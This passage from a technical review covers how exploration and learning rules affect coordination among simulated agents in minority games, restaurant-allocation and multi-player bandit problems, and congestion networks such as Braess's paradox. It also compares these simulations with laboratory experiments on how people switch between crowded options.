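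The followers earned less than the Q-learners with fixed preferences. Because they moved together, they often crowded the side that had recently won, and after two or three wins in a row that side won less than half the time. An individual follower would not necessarily have done better by choosing the other side, since in a close split its own move could make that side the larger one. As in the sorted crowd of Zheng and colleagues, some agents did worse than others in a way that benefited the population, but here a whole group did worse instead of one agent.

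The best mixture did better than either rule alone, but Zhang and colleagues compared it with Q-learners at only one exploration rate and one learning rate. A uniform population of softmax learners that observe the last attendance can reach the minimum volatility. The experiment therefore shows that classical agents can improve a particular population of Q-learners, but not that the best population must be mixed.

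### Agents that adjust their probabilities directly

Q-learners and classical agents usually choose the option with the highest score. Rao, Han and Xu (2025) instead studied agents that use a rule called REINFORCE to learn the probability of taking each action. *Network Analysis on the Symmetric Coordination in a Reinforcement-Learning-Based Minority Game* (Shao, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes that work and analyses the correlations among such agents.

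A REINFORCE agent keeps a number for each action after each history, which expresses how strongly it prefers that action. A softmax rule turns these preferences into probabilities. The agent plays a series of rounds, called an episode, with its probabilities unchanged, and records its choices and wins. It then revises the preferences behind each choice it made by

learning rate × return × gradient of the logarithm of the choice's probability

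The return is the number of wins in the episode. With two actions, the gradient is proportional to the probability the agent gave to the action it did not take. An unlikely choice followed by many wins therefore changes the preferences far more than a choice the agent was almost certain to make. Unlike a Q-learner, the agent does not estimate the future reward from each state.

Shao and colleagues simulated 201 such agents with a learning rate of 0.001 and a memory of five rounds, which gives 32 possible histories. Volatility was well below 0.25 at temperatures from 0.00001 to 0.005. These temperatures are not comparable with those for Q-learners, because preferences and estimated rewards have different scales. At a temperature of 0.001, which they studied in detail, no agents became permanent goers or stayers, and each agent's sequence of choices looked disordered. In their review, Zheng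 and colleagues also describe individual behaviour under this rule as nearly random, with a weak negative correlation across the population.

However, the agents cannot all have had the same probabilities, because they saw the same history, and identical agents with identical information cannot do better than coin-flipping. After a given history, some agents must have been more likely to go than others, even if every agent went about half the time overall.

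The correlations between agents support the same conclusion. Among the 20,100 pairs, 699 had a correlation above 0.3 and 804 had one below −0.3, together about 7.5 per cent. Agents flipping coins independently would almost never produce such values over the 2,000 rounds whose choices Shao and colleagues display. If each agent instead had its own fixed response to each of the 32 histories, drawn at random, and all the histories were equally common, the correlations would have a standard deviation of about 1/√32, or 0.18. About 9 per cent of pairs would then lie beyond ±0.3, which is close to the observed share. The agents may therefore have been sorted within each history without having lasting roles, like agent 39 in the simulations of Zheng and colleagues, which went after one attendance and stayed at home after another.

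The variance identity depends on the average correlation, which can be estimated from the excess of negative pairs. If the correlations follow a normal distribution, the two counts imply an average of about −0.005. For 201 agents, the lowest possible average is −1/201, which is also about −0.005 and gives the minimum volatility. The estimate is too rough to determine the volatility, since an average of −0.003 would give a volatility of 0.1. But it shows that strong correlations in individual pairs can nearly cancel, leaving a tiny negative average that removes most of the variance.

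Shao and colleagues also tested for sorting by comparing the numbers of goers and stayers in each round, and found them nearly equal throughout training. This test cannot rule out sorting, because 100 permanent goers and 101 permanent stayers would also give nearly equal numbers. The records of individual choices are better evidence that no agent had a permanent role. Testing whether the agents had sorted within each history would require comparing how likely each one was to go, given the same history.

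The study's main method was to link every pair of agents whose correlation was above 0.3 or below −0.3. The network of positive links contained 214 triangles, groups of three agents that all tended to act alike, while the network of negative links contained only one triangle. Much of this difference arises because the agents have only two choices. In any round, at least two of any three agents choose the same side, so it is hard for all three to oppose one another. Neither network depended on a few highly connected agents, so the coordination does not seem to rely on leaders.

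Coordination of this kind formed slowly. The number of links grew during the first 20,000 rounds, and the networks stopped changing only after about 100,000. In Zheng and colleagues' example run, the Q-learners formed their efficient pattern in 800 rounds.

### Different learning and exploration rates

When a uniform population of softmax Q-learners already reaches the minimum volatility at its best exploration rate, mixing exploration rates cannot reduce volatility further. A mixture could still help agents settle faster, cope with changing conditions, or coordinate with less information.

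Catteeuw and Manderick (2012), in *Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents in the Minority Game*, report that coordination can improve when agents use different learning parameters or evolve them. They also find that a learning rule that works well when everyone uses it can lose to other rules in direct competition. A conference paper of almost the same title, *Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents in Minority Games*, also uses an evolutionary algorithm to examine whether agents benefit from being able to change their parameters. These findings make mixed parameters a plausible way to improve a population, but a mix that outperforms one setting shared by all agents does not necessarily outperform the best shared setting.

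The variance identity gives one reason to concentrate exploration in a few agents. Suppose that 100 of 101 agents have sorted evenly and never explore, while the last always chooses at random. The volatility is 0.0025, the minimum. If all 101 agents shared that exploration equally, each would have an ε just under 0.01, and the volatility of a sorted crowd would be about 0.0074. But agents still need to explore before they sort, so unequal exploration would be most useful after the crowd has settled.

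Unequal learning rates can also do harm. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates two groups of 100 Q-learning commuters on a simplified version of the Amsterdam metro. The average learning rate stayed at 0.2, but one group learned up to five times as fast as the other, with rates of 0.33 and 0.07 at the extreme. All agents explored at the same rate, which fell over time. With equal learning rates, total travel costs eventually reached the optimum. With very unequal rates, this took thousands of rounds longer, and after a hypothetical new connection opened, some combinations of rates never led to the optimum. In several cases the faster learners also kept an advantage over the slower ones. The two groups started from different stations, so the result may not hold for agents with different learning rates who share a single bar.

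Unequal rates can also arise because they benefit individuals. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) studied a road network where self-interested drivers end up on an inefficient route (*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*). They supposed that each agent had its own designer, who chose its parameters. Travel times were shorter when all agents learned quickly from their own results and slowly from those of others. But under those settings, a single agent could gain by learning more slowly from its own results. In the combinations where no designer could gain by changing their agent's parameters, agents had different parameters, and the population did little or no better than in the inefficient equilibrium. This conflict between individual and collective benefit might be milder in a minority game, because its most efficient outcomes are equilibria.

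A third possible effect of different learning rates is to preserve variety. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that, in repeated games, different rates preserved a population's initial diversity of strategies long enough for reciprocity to produce cooperation. The paper suggests, but does not test, that they might also help with coordination problems.

Results about mixed learning rules also depend on what "efficient" means. Galla and De Martino (2007), in *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games*, analysed classical populations in which some agents used the standard rule and each of the others adjusted its scores differently. They found that an efficient phase exists if standard agents make up any fixed share of the population, however small. Here "efficient" means that past results do not help predict which side will win. If attendance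 were 20 or 81 with equal probability after every history, the bar would be perfectly efficient in this sense but have a volatility of 9.2.

### Which differences matter

Agents with the same information can beat coin-flipping only if their choice probabilities differ within a round. They do not need permanent roles or differences built in by a designer.

| Population | Source of the differences | Effect on efficiency |
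|---|---|---|
| Classical agents with short memories | Random built-in strategies | Not sufficient: agents still herd |
| Classical agents with 2^m/N near 0.34 | Random built-in strategies | Sufficient to beat coin-flipping |
| Classical agents with short and long memories | Built-in memory lengths | Helpful with seven strategies each; no clear benefit with two |
| Classical agents and Q-learners | Built-in learning rules | Helpful up to about 73 per cent classical agents |
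| Uniform softmax Q-learners at moderate temperatures | Preferences acquired by chance | Sufficient to reach the minimum; built-in differences unnecessary |
| Uniform REINFORCE agents | Learned responses, probably different for each history | Sufficient to beat coin-flipping; permanent roles unnecessary |
| Metro commuters with unequal learning rates | Built-in learning rates | Unnecessary, and sometimes harmful |

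Differences improve efficiency only if they divide the agents in roughly the right proportion. A population with 80 permanent goers and 21 permanent stayers is as sharply divided as one with 50 and 51, but its volatility is 8.6. Built-in preferences would have to match the capacity in advance and would be wrong as soon as the capacity changed. Learners can find the right division, but only if they keep exploring until they reach it.

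## Simulations with many resources, roads and radio channels

Agents choosing between two options only have to divide in the right proportion. When there are as many options as agents, each agent has to find one that nobody else has taken, and this can fail in many more ways. Exploration can help by giving agents information or by separating agents that would otherwise act alike. On some road networks, it also helps by moving agents away from an equilibrium that is bad for everyone.

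### One meal per restaurant

In the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, N agents choose each day among N restaurants that each have a single meal. The problem is named after the cheap lunch places where Kolkata's labourers used to eat, and where anyone who found the food gone had no time to walk to another restaurant. If several agents arrive at the same restaurant, one of them is picked at random to eat. Everyone could eat if each agent went to a different restaurant, whereas at least 51 of the 101 agents in the minority game must lose.

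Sinha and Chakrabarti (2019), in *Phase transition in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem*, derive what happens when everyone chooses at random. Each agent misses a given restaurant with probability 1 − 1/N, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − 1/N)^N

The probability that a restaurant stays empty is 0.366 for 100 agents and approaches 1/e, or 0.368, as N grows. About 37 per cent of the restaurants therefore stay empty. The other 63 per cent, or 1 − 1/e, serve somebody, and the same share of agents eat. Random choice is much more wasteful here than in the minority game, where agents who flip coins win only 7 per cent less often than they could.

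*The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (2007) found that following or avoiding the previous day's crowds did no better than random choice, and that some limited forms of learning did worse.

Agents do better if they tend to return to the same place. *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence* (Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti, 2023) simulates a crowd-avoiding rule. When n agents choose the same restaurant, each returns the next day with probability 1/n and otherwise picks another restaurant at random. About 80 per cent of restaurants then serve somebody, and the agents reach this level in about eight days, even when there are 51,200 of them.

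Occupancy stalls at 80 per cent because the rule empties restaurants as fast as it fills them. On average, one agent returns to each occupied restaurant. With 80 of 100 restaurants in use, about 80 agents return and 20 look elsewhere, mostly choosing restaurants that are already occupied. Both members of a pair leave with probability ¼, which can leave their restaurant empty.

This problem disappears if the agent that ate at a restaurant always returns to it. A restaurant that has served somebody then never becomes empty again, and eventually everyone eats every day. Biswas and colleagues found that this takes about eN days for N agents, or roughly 270 days for 100 agents and 4,300 for 1,600. Most of that time is spent filling the last few vacancies. When only one of 100 agents is still hungry, it switches restaurants on half of all days, with a 1 in 99 chance each time of finding the empty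 one, so it needs about 198 days on average.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that 80 per cent may be the most that agents who remember only the previous day can achieve in a time that does not grow with N. That limit seems too low. If a share u of restaurants is empty, the same share of agents is hungry. About half of these agents move, and a fraction u of those find a vacancy, so u falls by roughly u²/2 per day, regardless of N. By this estimate, the modified rule fills 90 per cent of restaurants in about two weeks and 95 per cent in about five weeks.

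Sinha and Chakrabarti measured the trade-off between speed and waste by setting the probability that an agent returns to the same restaurant to n^(−a). At a = 1 this is the crowd-avoiding rule, and at smaller values agents are more likely to stay. When a is near zero, halving it reduces the share of empty restaurants by about 43 per cent, but the crowd takes 2.3 times as long to settle. When a is zero, nobody moves, and the share of occupied restaurants stays at its first-day level of 63 per cent. The lose-and-switch rule in the minority game has the same trade-off.

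All the restaurants are equally good in these simulations, so agents have nothing to learn about quality by moving. Random moves help only by breaking ties among agents with the same rule.

Results also depend on what happens in a collision. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *AI-Farol*, describe a version in which a restaurant with several visitors serves none of them. Random choice then uses only 37 per cent of capacity, and they put the range for learning rules at 50 to 80 per cent. These figures are not comparable with those for the other version, because when the crowd-avoiding rule leaves 20 of 100 agents hungry in that version, as few as 60 restaurants may have exactly one visitor. *Multi-Group Dynamics with Tolerant Switching in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (2025) studies agents that reduce collisions by forming "dining clubs" whose members agree to avoid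 each other.

### Servers and unknown locations

Computers that send tasks to servers face the restaurant problem if each server can process one task at a time. In *Improving Server Utilization in a Distributed Computing Set-up with Independent Clients*, Chakrabarti and Ghosh (2016) studied clients that know only the results of their own past requests. In the published version, *Emergence of anti-coordination through reinforcement learning in generalized minority games* (2022), they proved that a large class of strategies that try to use information about other agents' strategies converge to uniformly random choice. Clients using these strategies end up with the same 63 per cent utilization as they would without any information. Chakrabarti and Ghosh instead propose reinforcement-learning strategies, which reduce collisions. A likely reason is that clients with the same rule have different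 successes and so come to prefer different servers. Exploration separates identical clients here, as it separates identical Q-learners in the bar problem.

Taxi drivers have a harder problem, because they don't know which neighbourhoods currently have passengers. *Mean Field Equilibria for Competitive Exploration in Resource Sharing Settings* (Yang, Iyer and Frazier, 2016) models agents spread over many locations, each of which switches at random between productive and unproductive. An agent sees only the state of its own location and the number of agents there. From time to time it decides whether to stay or move to a random location it knows nothing about.

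Yang and colleagues analyse the limit of infinitely many agents and locations. They show that an equilibrium exists in which each agent leaves when the number of agents at its location exceeds a threshold, which differs between productive and unproductive locations. Exploration in this model mainly provides information, since an agent has to visit a location to find out what it offers, but it also reduces crowding.

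This equilibrium is not necessarily efficient. For example, if the agents at a productive location split a fixed reward equally, a newcomer earns a share without adding anything to the total. Yang and colleagues propose using the model to assess subsidies or charges that would encourage or discourage moving. They do not show that agents could learn the equilibrium by trial and error.

### Radio channels and Musical Chairs

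Radio devices that share a band have to find good channels and avoid each other. Computer scientists study this as a multi-player bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In each round, each of N players chooses one of K channels, where K is larger than N. Each channel gives a random reward with an unknown average, and players that choose the same channel get nothing.

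A standard rule for one player can fail badly here. Suppose two players share two channels that give average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. Either player alone would learn to use the first. If both use it, they collide and receive nothing, while on separate channels they would receive 1.7 in total. If both treat the collisions as evidence that the first channel is poor, they may move to the second and collide again.

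*Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015) examines an earlier algorithm called MEGA, whose players use ε-greedy choice with a falling ε and may leave a channel for a random period after a collision. With these random waits, collisions become rarer but never stop. In some cases where players come and go, the total loss grows in proportion to the length of the game.

Rosenski and colleagues propose an algorithm called Musical Chairs, in which every player follows the same steps without communicating:

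1. For a fixed number of rounds, T₀, the player picks channels at random. It records the average reward of each channel, leaving out collisions, and counts how often it collides.
2. It estimates the number of players. All the others avoid its channel with probability (1 − 1/K)^(N−1), so it can work out N from the share of rounds without a collision.
3. It ranks the channels by average reward and keeps the best N.
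4. It picks one of these at random in each round until it has a round without a collision. It then stays on that channel permanently.

With ten channels, for example, a player that avoids collisions in 59 per cent of rounds concludes that there are six players, because 0.9⁵ = 0.59. With seven players the share would be 53 per cent. The six players then compete for the six best channels. A player that has a channel keeps it even if others collide with it later, so the number of players still searching can only fall. The last player finds the remaining channel after six rounds on average.

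Rosenski and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected total loss compared with the best assignment is at most

T₀ × N + 2e²N²

however long the game lasts. The second term, the cost of the final search, is about 530 for six players. The first is usually far larger. With ten channels, an allowed ranking error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1, the formula for T₀ gives about 133,000 rounds, so the bound on the cost of exploration is about 800,000. Exploration thus provides information in the first phase and breaks ties in the last, and information accounts for nearly all of the guaranteed cost.

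Later algorithms reduce this loss. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) describes one that starts with Musical Chairs to put the players on different channels, so that they can rotate through all the channels without colliding while they learn which are best. In *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited* (2017), players keep learning after they find a channel, and leave it if their estimates no longer place it among the best. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (2021) deals with players that cannot distinguish a collision from a poor reward.

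Under permanent assignments, a player that ends up on a poor channel stays there. In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, Cigler and Faltings consider two agents that want the same resource. An equilibrium that gives it to one of them is efficient but unfair, while the equilibrium in which both randomise is fair but inefficient. Permanent assignments also cause problems when players enter or leave. Rosenski and colleagues handle this by restarting the whole algorithm at regular intervals, so the players lose reward to exploration after each restart.

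### Braess's paradox

In the minority game, the restaurant problem and the basic bandit problem, the best outcomes are equilibria, so agents can stay in them once they find them. But on some road networks, selfish drivers leave the best outcome even after reaching it.

In Braess's paradox, a new road makes everyone's journey longer. *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) gives the classic example of six drivers with two routes. Three drivers take each route, and every journey lasts 83 minutes. A new link between the routes creates a third route. In the new equilibrium, two drivers take each of the three, and every journey lasts 92 minutes.

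Carissimo and colleagues simulated a version with many drivers. Let u be the share of drivers that take the upper route, d the share that take the lower route, and c the share that take the crossing route, which uses the link. Their cost formulas simplify to

- upper route: 1 + c + u
- lower route: 1 + c + d
- crossing route: 1 + c

The crossing is never slower than the other routes, so in equilibrium everyone takes it, and each trip takes 2 units of time. If half the drivers took the upper route and half the lower one, each trip would take only 1.5. When the upper and lower routes are equally busy, the average travel time is 1.5 + c²/2, where c is the share of drivers who take the crossing, so every driver who avoids it shortens the others' trips.

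Random choice therefore works surprisingly well, because it moves agents away from a bad equilibrium. If everyone picked among the three routes at random, a third would take the crossing and the average cost would be about 1.56.

A low exploration rate has almost no such direct effect. If all drivers prefer the crossing and ε is 0.01, random choices divert less than 1 per cent of them, and the average cost is still about 1.99. Yet in Carissimo's earlier simulations, drivers coordinated best at about this rate because of what they learned.

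The 100 drivers in the 2025 simulations were ε-greedy Q-learners, each with one value per route and no information about the last round. They played 100,000 rounds with ε fixed at 0.01, and Carissimo and colleagues repeated each setting 40 times. Under many settings the average cost moved in cycles, falling suddenly from near 2 towards 1.5 and then gradually rising back.

Outdated estimates can explain the gradual rise. Suppose most drivers have just moved to the upper and lower routes, where the cost is about 1.5. They still estimate the cost of the crossing at about 2, because it was full when they last used it. Its cost is now about 1, but a driver discovers this only by trying it, which happens about once in 300 rounds. With a learning rate of 0.6, one try lowers the estimate from 2 to 1.4, and the driver switches. The others follow at different times, so the crossing fills up slowly.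 Once it is nearly full, many drivers may leave within a short time because their old estimates of the other routes are more favourable.

Such delays can also explain why drivers in these simulations did worse when they learned quickly from others' results. When drivers learned the travel times of other routes as quickly as those of their own, they noticed sooner that the crossing was fast, so the cycles disappeared.

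Individual drivers benefit from noticing this early. When all the others use ε = 0.01, a single driver gains by exploring more, so exploration rates create the same conflict between individual and group interests as learning rates. Beating the equilibrium cost of 2 is a weak test on this network because random choice achieves 1.56, so the cycles should also be compared with random choice.

Some recent methods add a coordinator. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) uses recommendations to steer ε-greedy Q-learners away from the inefficient equilibrium. In the example with six drivers, the 2025 route-recommendation system used Q-learning to assign routes one driver at a time and sent nobody over the new link. Such a system can search for an assignment that is good for the group, but drivers have to follow its advice even when another route would be faster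 for them.

### Separating an agent's effect from other agents' exploration

A designer could instead reward agents for the whole group's result, G. This removes the conflict between individual and group, but makes it hard for each agent to tell what its own action contributed. Suppose 1,000 agents choose restaurants at random and G is the number of restaurants that serve somebody. G typically varies by about ten from one day to the next, while a single agent's choice changes it by at most one.

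A difference reward isolates that contribution by comparing the actual result with the result without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions except agent i's)

An agent gets 1 if it is alone at a restaurant, because the restaurant would otherwise be empty, and 0 if it shares the restaurant. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a test of a similar reward in a bar problem with seven nights. The agents kept a value for each night and used softmax choice with a falling temperature. Under a conventional reward, the group's results were poor and got worse as the agents learned. The difference-type reward avoided this because it depended much less on the number of agents.

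Other agents' exploration can still distort a difference reward. An agent that usually eats alone gets 0 instead of 1 whenever an explorer visits its restaurant. HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, call this exploratory action noise. When they switched exploration off after 1,000 rounds of learning, performance fell because the agents had adapted to the noise and learned policies that relied on each other's random actions.

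Their CLEAN method keeps exploration out of the agents' actual behaviour. *Feature Selection as a Multiagent Coordination Problem* (2016) sets out the steps. First, every agent takes its highest-valued action. Each agent then privately picks an alternative action, usually at random, and calculates how the group would have done if it alone had taken that action:

Cᵢ = G(actions with agent i's alternative) − G(actual actions)

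An agent calculates a reward of +1 if it shares a restaurant and considers an empty one, and −1 if it eats alone and considers joining another agent. In both cases it learns from the result without disturbing other agents.

HolmesParker and colleagues tested the method with 1,000 Q-learners whose actions added up to a total, x. The group's result was

G(x) = x × exp(−(x − 175)²/175²)

If each agent added one unit, x would be 1,000 and the result would be almost zero, so most agents had to hold back. With CLEAN rewards, the group came close to the best possible result and did five times as well as with difference rewards, the next best method. Agents that received G itself did poorly. In *CLEAN Rewards to Improve Coordination by Removing Exploratory Action Noise*, HolmesParker and colleagues also report that the method outperformed both alternatives in two different tasks.

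The method requires agents to calculate the group's result for actions that nobody took. A program can do this in a simulation if it has the formula for G and the data the formula needs, but a driver or radio device usually lacks both. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a related comparison to reward agents for finding complementary behaviours instead of repeating each other's exploration.

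Private exploration mainly provides information, and agents may still need randomness to break ties. Two agents that share a restaurant can both calculate that moving to the same empty restaurant would add a meal. If both go there, they collide again and leave their old restaurant empty. One advantage of choosing at random which alternatives to consider is that the agents may consider different ones, which makes another collision less likely.

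## Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory experiment, researchers choose the group size, the payoffs and the information, but each person decides how often to try something different, whereas a programmer sets how much simulated agents explore. Zheng and colleagues call for behavioural experiments to test whether people show the same regimes as their simulated agents. The main experiments on crowded choices are older than those simulations and had other aims, but they show how close groups of people come to an efficient split and, in part, why individuals change sides.

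### The minority game in small groups

In *Coordination and Self-Organization in Minority Games*, Bottazzi and Devetag (2002) had groups of five play 100 rounds of a minority game, with a fixed payoff for each win. At most two of the five players can win a round, and players choosing by coin flip would average 1.56 winners. On average, groups did better than this in every version of the experiment, and the advantage was statistically significant in most cases, according to a later account of the work, *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (2007). Groups also seemed to do better when the screen displayed the results of several past rounds rather than just the last. Showing players how everyone else had chosen did not help.

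In *Successful strategies in repeated minority games* (Chmura and Pitz, 2006), groups of nine students chose between two roads 100 times. The researchers paid them in euros for each win. In six groups, players learned only whether they had won. In six others, they also learned how many people had taken each road, much like the simulated agents that see the last attendance. The reported standard deviations correspond to a volatility of about 0.21 without this information and 0.12 with it. Choosing by coin flip gives 0.25, and the minimum for nine players is 0.028.

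The difference in earnings was smaller. Coin-flippers would average 36.3 points over the 100 rounds, and a perfectly coordinated group would average 44.4. Players averaged 37.4 when they were not shown the attendance and 40.8 when they were, so the informed groups achieved a little over half of the possible gain over coin-flipping. Results also varied a lot between groups. Two of the six uninformed groups did no better than coin-flippers, while the best informed group reached a volatility of 0.05.

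These two experiments gave conflicting results on whether more information about the crowd helps, perhaps because their groups differed in size. Among five players, the losing side has three to five members, so the result alone narrows attendance to three possibilities, compared with five possibilities among nine players.

Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner (2011), in *The Minority Game Unpacked*, replaced the individual players with teams, so that they could record the discussions. Three teams of three people played 100 rounds in separate rooms, and a winning team received 0.75 euros to share. With three players, either one team wins or nobody does, so the share of rounds with a winner, w, determines the volatility:

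volatility = 0.75 − (2/3) × w

Choosing by coin flip gives w = 0.75 and the usual volatility of 0.25. Ten of the twelve groups did better than this, and all but one had more winners in the last 25 rounds than in the first 25.

### Two unequal roads

*Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) reports the longest of these experiments, in which groups of 18 students chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The travel times in minutes were 6 + 2m on the main road and 12 + 3s on the side road, where m and s are the numbers of drivers on each road. In equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and 6 take the side road. Every trip then lasts 30 minutes, so nobody has to lose, unlike in the minority game.

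A driver earned 40 points minus the travel time, and each point was worth 0.015 Deutschmarks. At the equilibrium, a student would have earned about 43 marks in an hour and a half, including the fixed payments. Drivers had little incentive to find the right road in any single round, because a driver who was the only one to deviate from the equilibrium lost less than 5 pfennigs.

The average number of drivers on the side road was almost exactly six, but the number kept fluctuating until the end. Volatility around the equilibrium was about 0.18 in the six groups whose drivers knew only their own travel times, and about 0.16 in the six groups whose drivers knew the times on both roads. All twelve groups were less volatile than the equilibrium in which every driver randomises alike, taking the main road with probability 0.68, which gives a volatility of 0.22. That equilibrium is a better benchmark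 than fair coin tosses, which would put an average of nine drivers on each road and give a volatility of 0.75.

Again, the gain in payoffs was modest. Calculated from the travel-time formulas, the fluctuations lowered the drivers' payoffs to about 9 per cent below equilibrium when they knew one travel time and 8 per cent below when they knew both. Randomising would have put payoffs 12 per cent below equilibrium.

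*An Extended Reinforcement Algorithm for Estimation of Human Behaviour in Experimental Congestion Games* (Chmura and Pitz, 2007) reports the same game with up to 90 players and payoffs adjusted to group size. Volatility was 0.19 in groups of 36 and 54 players, but 0.29 with 72 players and 0.28 with 90, both higher than under random choice.

| Experiment | Players | Rounds | Volatility | Volatility under random choice |
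|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devetag and colleagues | 3 teams | 100 | Below 0.25 in 10 of 12 groups | 0.25 |
| Chmura and Pitz, own result known | 9 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Chmura and Pitz, attendance known | 9 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Selten and colleagues, own travel time known | 18 | 200 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Selten and colleagues, both travel times known | 18 | 200 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Chmura and Pitz, larger groups | 36 to 90 | 100 | 0.19 to 0.29 | 0.22 |

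The last row is only weak evidence that large groups of people overshoot, as lose-and-switch agents do when their switching probability stays fixed while the group grows. About 30 per cent of players did switch at every size from 36 to 90, but there was only one session of each size. If rounds were independent, 100 rounds of random choice would give a volatility of 0.22 with a standard error of about 0.03, so the two highest values are only about two standard errors above 0.22.

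### How often people switch

In the 18-player game, an average of 27 per cent of drivers changed roads each round when they knew only their own travel time, and 24 per cent did when they knew the travel times on both roads. If they had chosen at random, 43 per cent would have changed. Players in the minority game also tend to repeat their choices. Bottazzi and Devetag found that many of their subjects did so more often than if they had chosen by coin flip, and the teams studied by Devetag and colleagues did too. Groups still differed widely. Chmura and Pitz report that in the nine-player game, an average of 0.59 people switched per round in one session and 5.17 in another.

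Whether switching declines with experience seems to depend on what information people have. Switching fell over time in all six of Selten and colleagues' sessions where drivers knew both travel times. In the six sessions where drivers knew only their own travel time, switching rose in two, fell in two and showed no clear trend in the other two.

To compare behaviour after good and bad results, Selten and colleagues counted how often each driver changed or stayed after earning less than the equilibrium payoff of 10 points, and after earning more. They combined the four counts into a coefficient:

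Q = (c₋s₊ − c₊s₋) / (c₋s₊ + c₊s₋)

Here c and s are the numbers of changes and stays, and the minus and plus signs mark bad and good payoffs. Q is 1 for someone who changes only after bad payoffs and stays only after good ones, and −1 for the reverse. A driver who changes after 40 per cent of bad payoffs and 20 per cent of good ones has a Q of 0.45.

Selten and colleagues classified 44 per cent of the drivers as direct responders. These drivers had a Q above 0.5, which means that their odds of changing roads were at least three times as high after a bad payoff as after a good one. Another 14 per cent, the contrary responders, had a Q below −0.5 and tended to change roads after a good payoff. The remaining 42 per cent fell in between. Four of the 216 drivers never changed roads.

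Having both types keeps the number of drivers on each road steadier. Suppose 14 drivers take the main road, two too many. Direct responders then tend to leave it, while contrary responders on the side road, who have just had a fast trip, tend to move onto it, so the two flows partly cancel. If everyone were a direct responder, the main road could empty too far. *The minority game* notes that differences among players were not enough to explain the coordination in Bottazzi and Devetag's data, and that the players' rules also had to adapt to each other.

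### Do frequent switchers earn less?

Players who switched more often tended to earn less. This was true of the drivers choosing between roads in all twelve sessions of Selten and colleagues, and of the players in eleven of Chmura and Pitz's twelve nine-player groups. Chmura and Pitz measured the rank correlation between switches and earnings, which would be −1 if ranking the players by switches gave the exact reverse of ranking them by earnings. It averaged −0.27 without attendance information and −0.54 with it.

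This doesn't establish that switching lowers earnings. A direct responder who happens to lose often will also switch often, so the losses may cause the switches. Switching could still lower earnings if many players react to the same result and move to the other side together. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign some people to switch more often than others.

*The Interactive Minority Game* offers some evidence that ignoring recent results can help. In this online experiment, one person at a time played against 94 computer agents. As the game became harder to predict, people turned to highly repetitive choices that ignored past results, and they still did better than random choice. Because the computer agents followed the classical rules, repetition might not work as well against other people.

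### Why a switch need not be exploration

By the definition used for Q-learners, a switch counts as exploration only if a person chooses at random or picks the option they rate lower from experience. Someone who switches after a loss because they now rate the other side higher is exploiting. A contrary responder who leaves a fast road because they expect it to be crowded the next day is also exploiting. A person can also explore by staying, if they rate the other option higher.

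People sometimes switch as part of a plan. Two people who share one good place can take turns, and *The minority game* cites signs of such turn-taking in route-choice experiments with small groups. Judged only by how often they switch, these players would seem the most restless of all, although their behaviour is completely regular.

Devetag and colleagues recorded teams' discussions, which show people's reasons more directly. About two thirds of the classified statements proposed a choice without justifying it. Among the main kinds of reasons given, 53.5 per cent concerned what other teams were doing and 32.5 per cent concerned the team's own past choices and results. Only 0.6 per cent of the suggestions about what to do proposed randomising. When teams could see each other's choices, they talked more about the others and less about themselves.

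Two independent raters classified the statements and agreed only moderately well, so the exact percentages are uncertain. People may also act in ways they do not discuss. But classification errors can't easily explain why almost none of the statements proposed randomising. This result also fits an experiment in which people could openly choose to leave the decision to chance. In Chmura, Güth and colleagues' *The Minority of Three-Game* (2010), only about a quarter of the players chose as if by coin toss.

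People sometimes switch to get information. Drivers who know only their own travel time have to use the other road to find out how fast it is. Selten and colleagues suggest that this is why groups of such drivers switched more. If it explains the whole difference, switching for information accounted for about a ninth of those groups' road changes. This estimate is rough, because the difference in average switching was only weakly significant. The motive is even weaker in the minority game, since players who know whether they won also know which side won.

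### Fitting learning models to people's choices

To estimate how much a person explores, researchers need a model of what that person has learned. They can assume, for example, that people update values as a Q-learner does and choose by the softmax rule. For any learning rate and temperature, they can then use the model to calculate the probability of each choice a person made, given that person's earlier choices and payoffs. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record, and researchers take the learning rate and temperature that maximize it as their estimates.

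The learning rate and the temperature are hard to estimate separately. Softmax choices depend only on the ratio of the gap between two values to the temperature, and a higher learning rate can widen the gap, so different pairs of parameters may fit the same choices almost equally well. Even the ratio is hard to estimate precisely from 100 choices. If a player is known to have departed from the better-rated action in 27 of 100 rounds, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5. And if the model leaves out something that people do, such as anticipating others, this distorts the temperature estimate and makes planned choices look random.

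Selten and colleagues instead simulated players who chose among four strategies: the main road, the side road, the direct response and the contrary response. Each strategy has a number called a propensity, and a player picks the strategy with a probability proportional to it. The payoff is then added to the propensity of the strategy used, as in Whitehead's urns. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each of 12,100 combinations of starting propensities. Only one combination, with propensities of 4, 3, 3 and 2, produced average results within the range of the twelve human sessions on six statistics.

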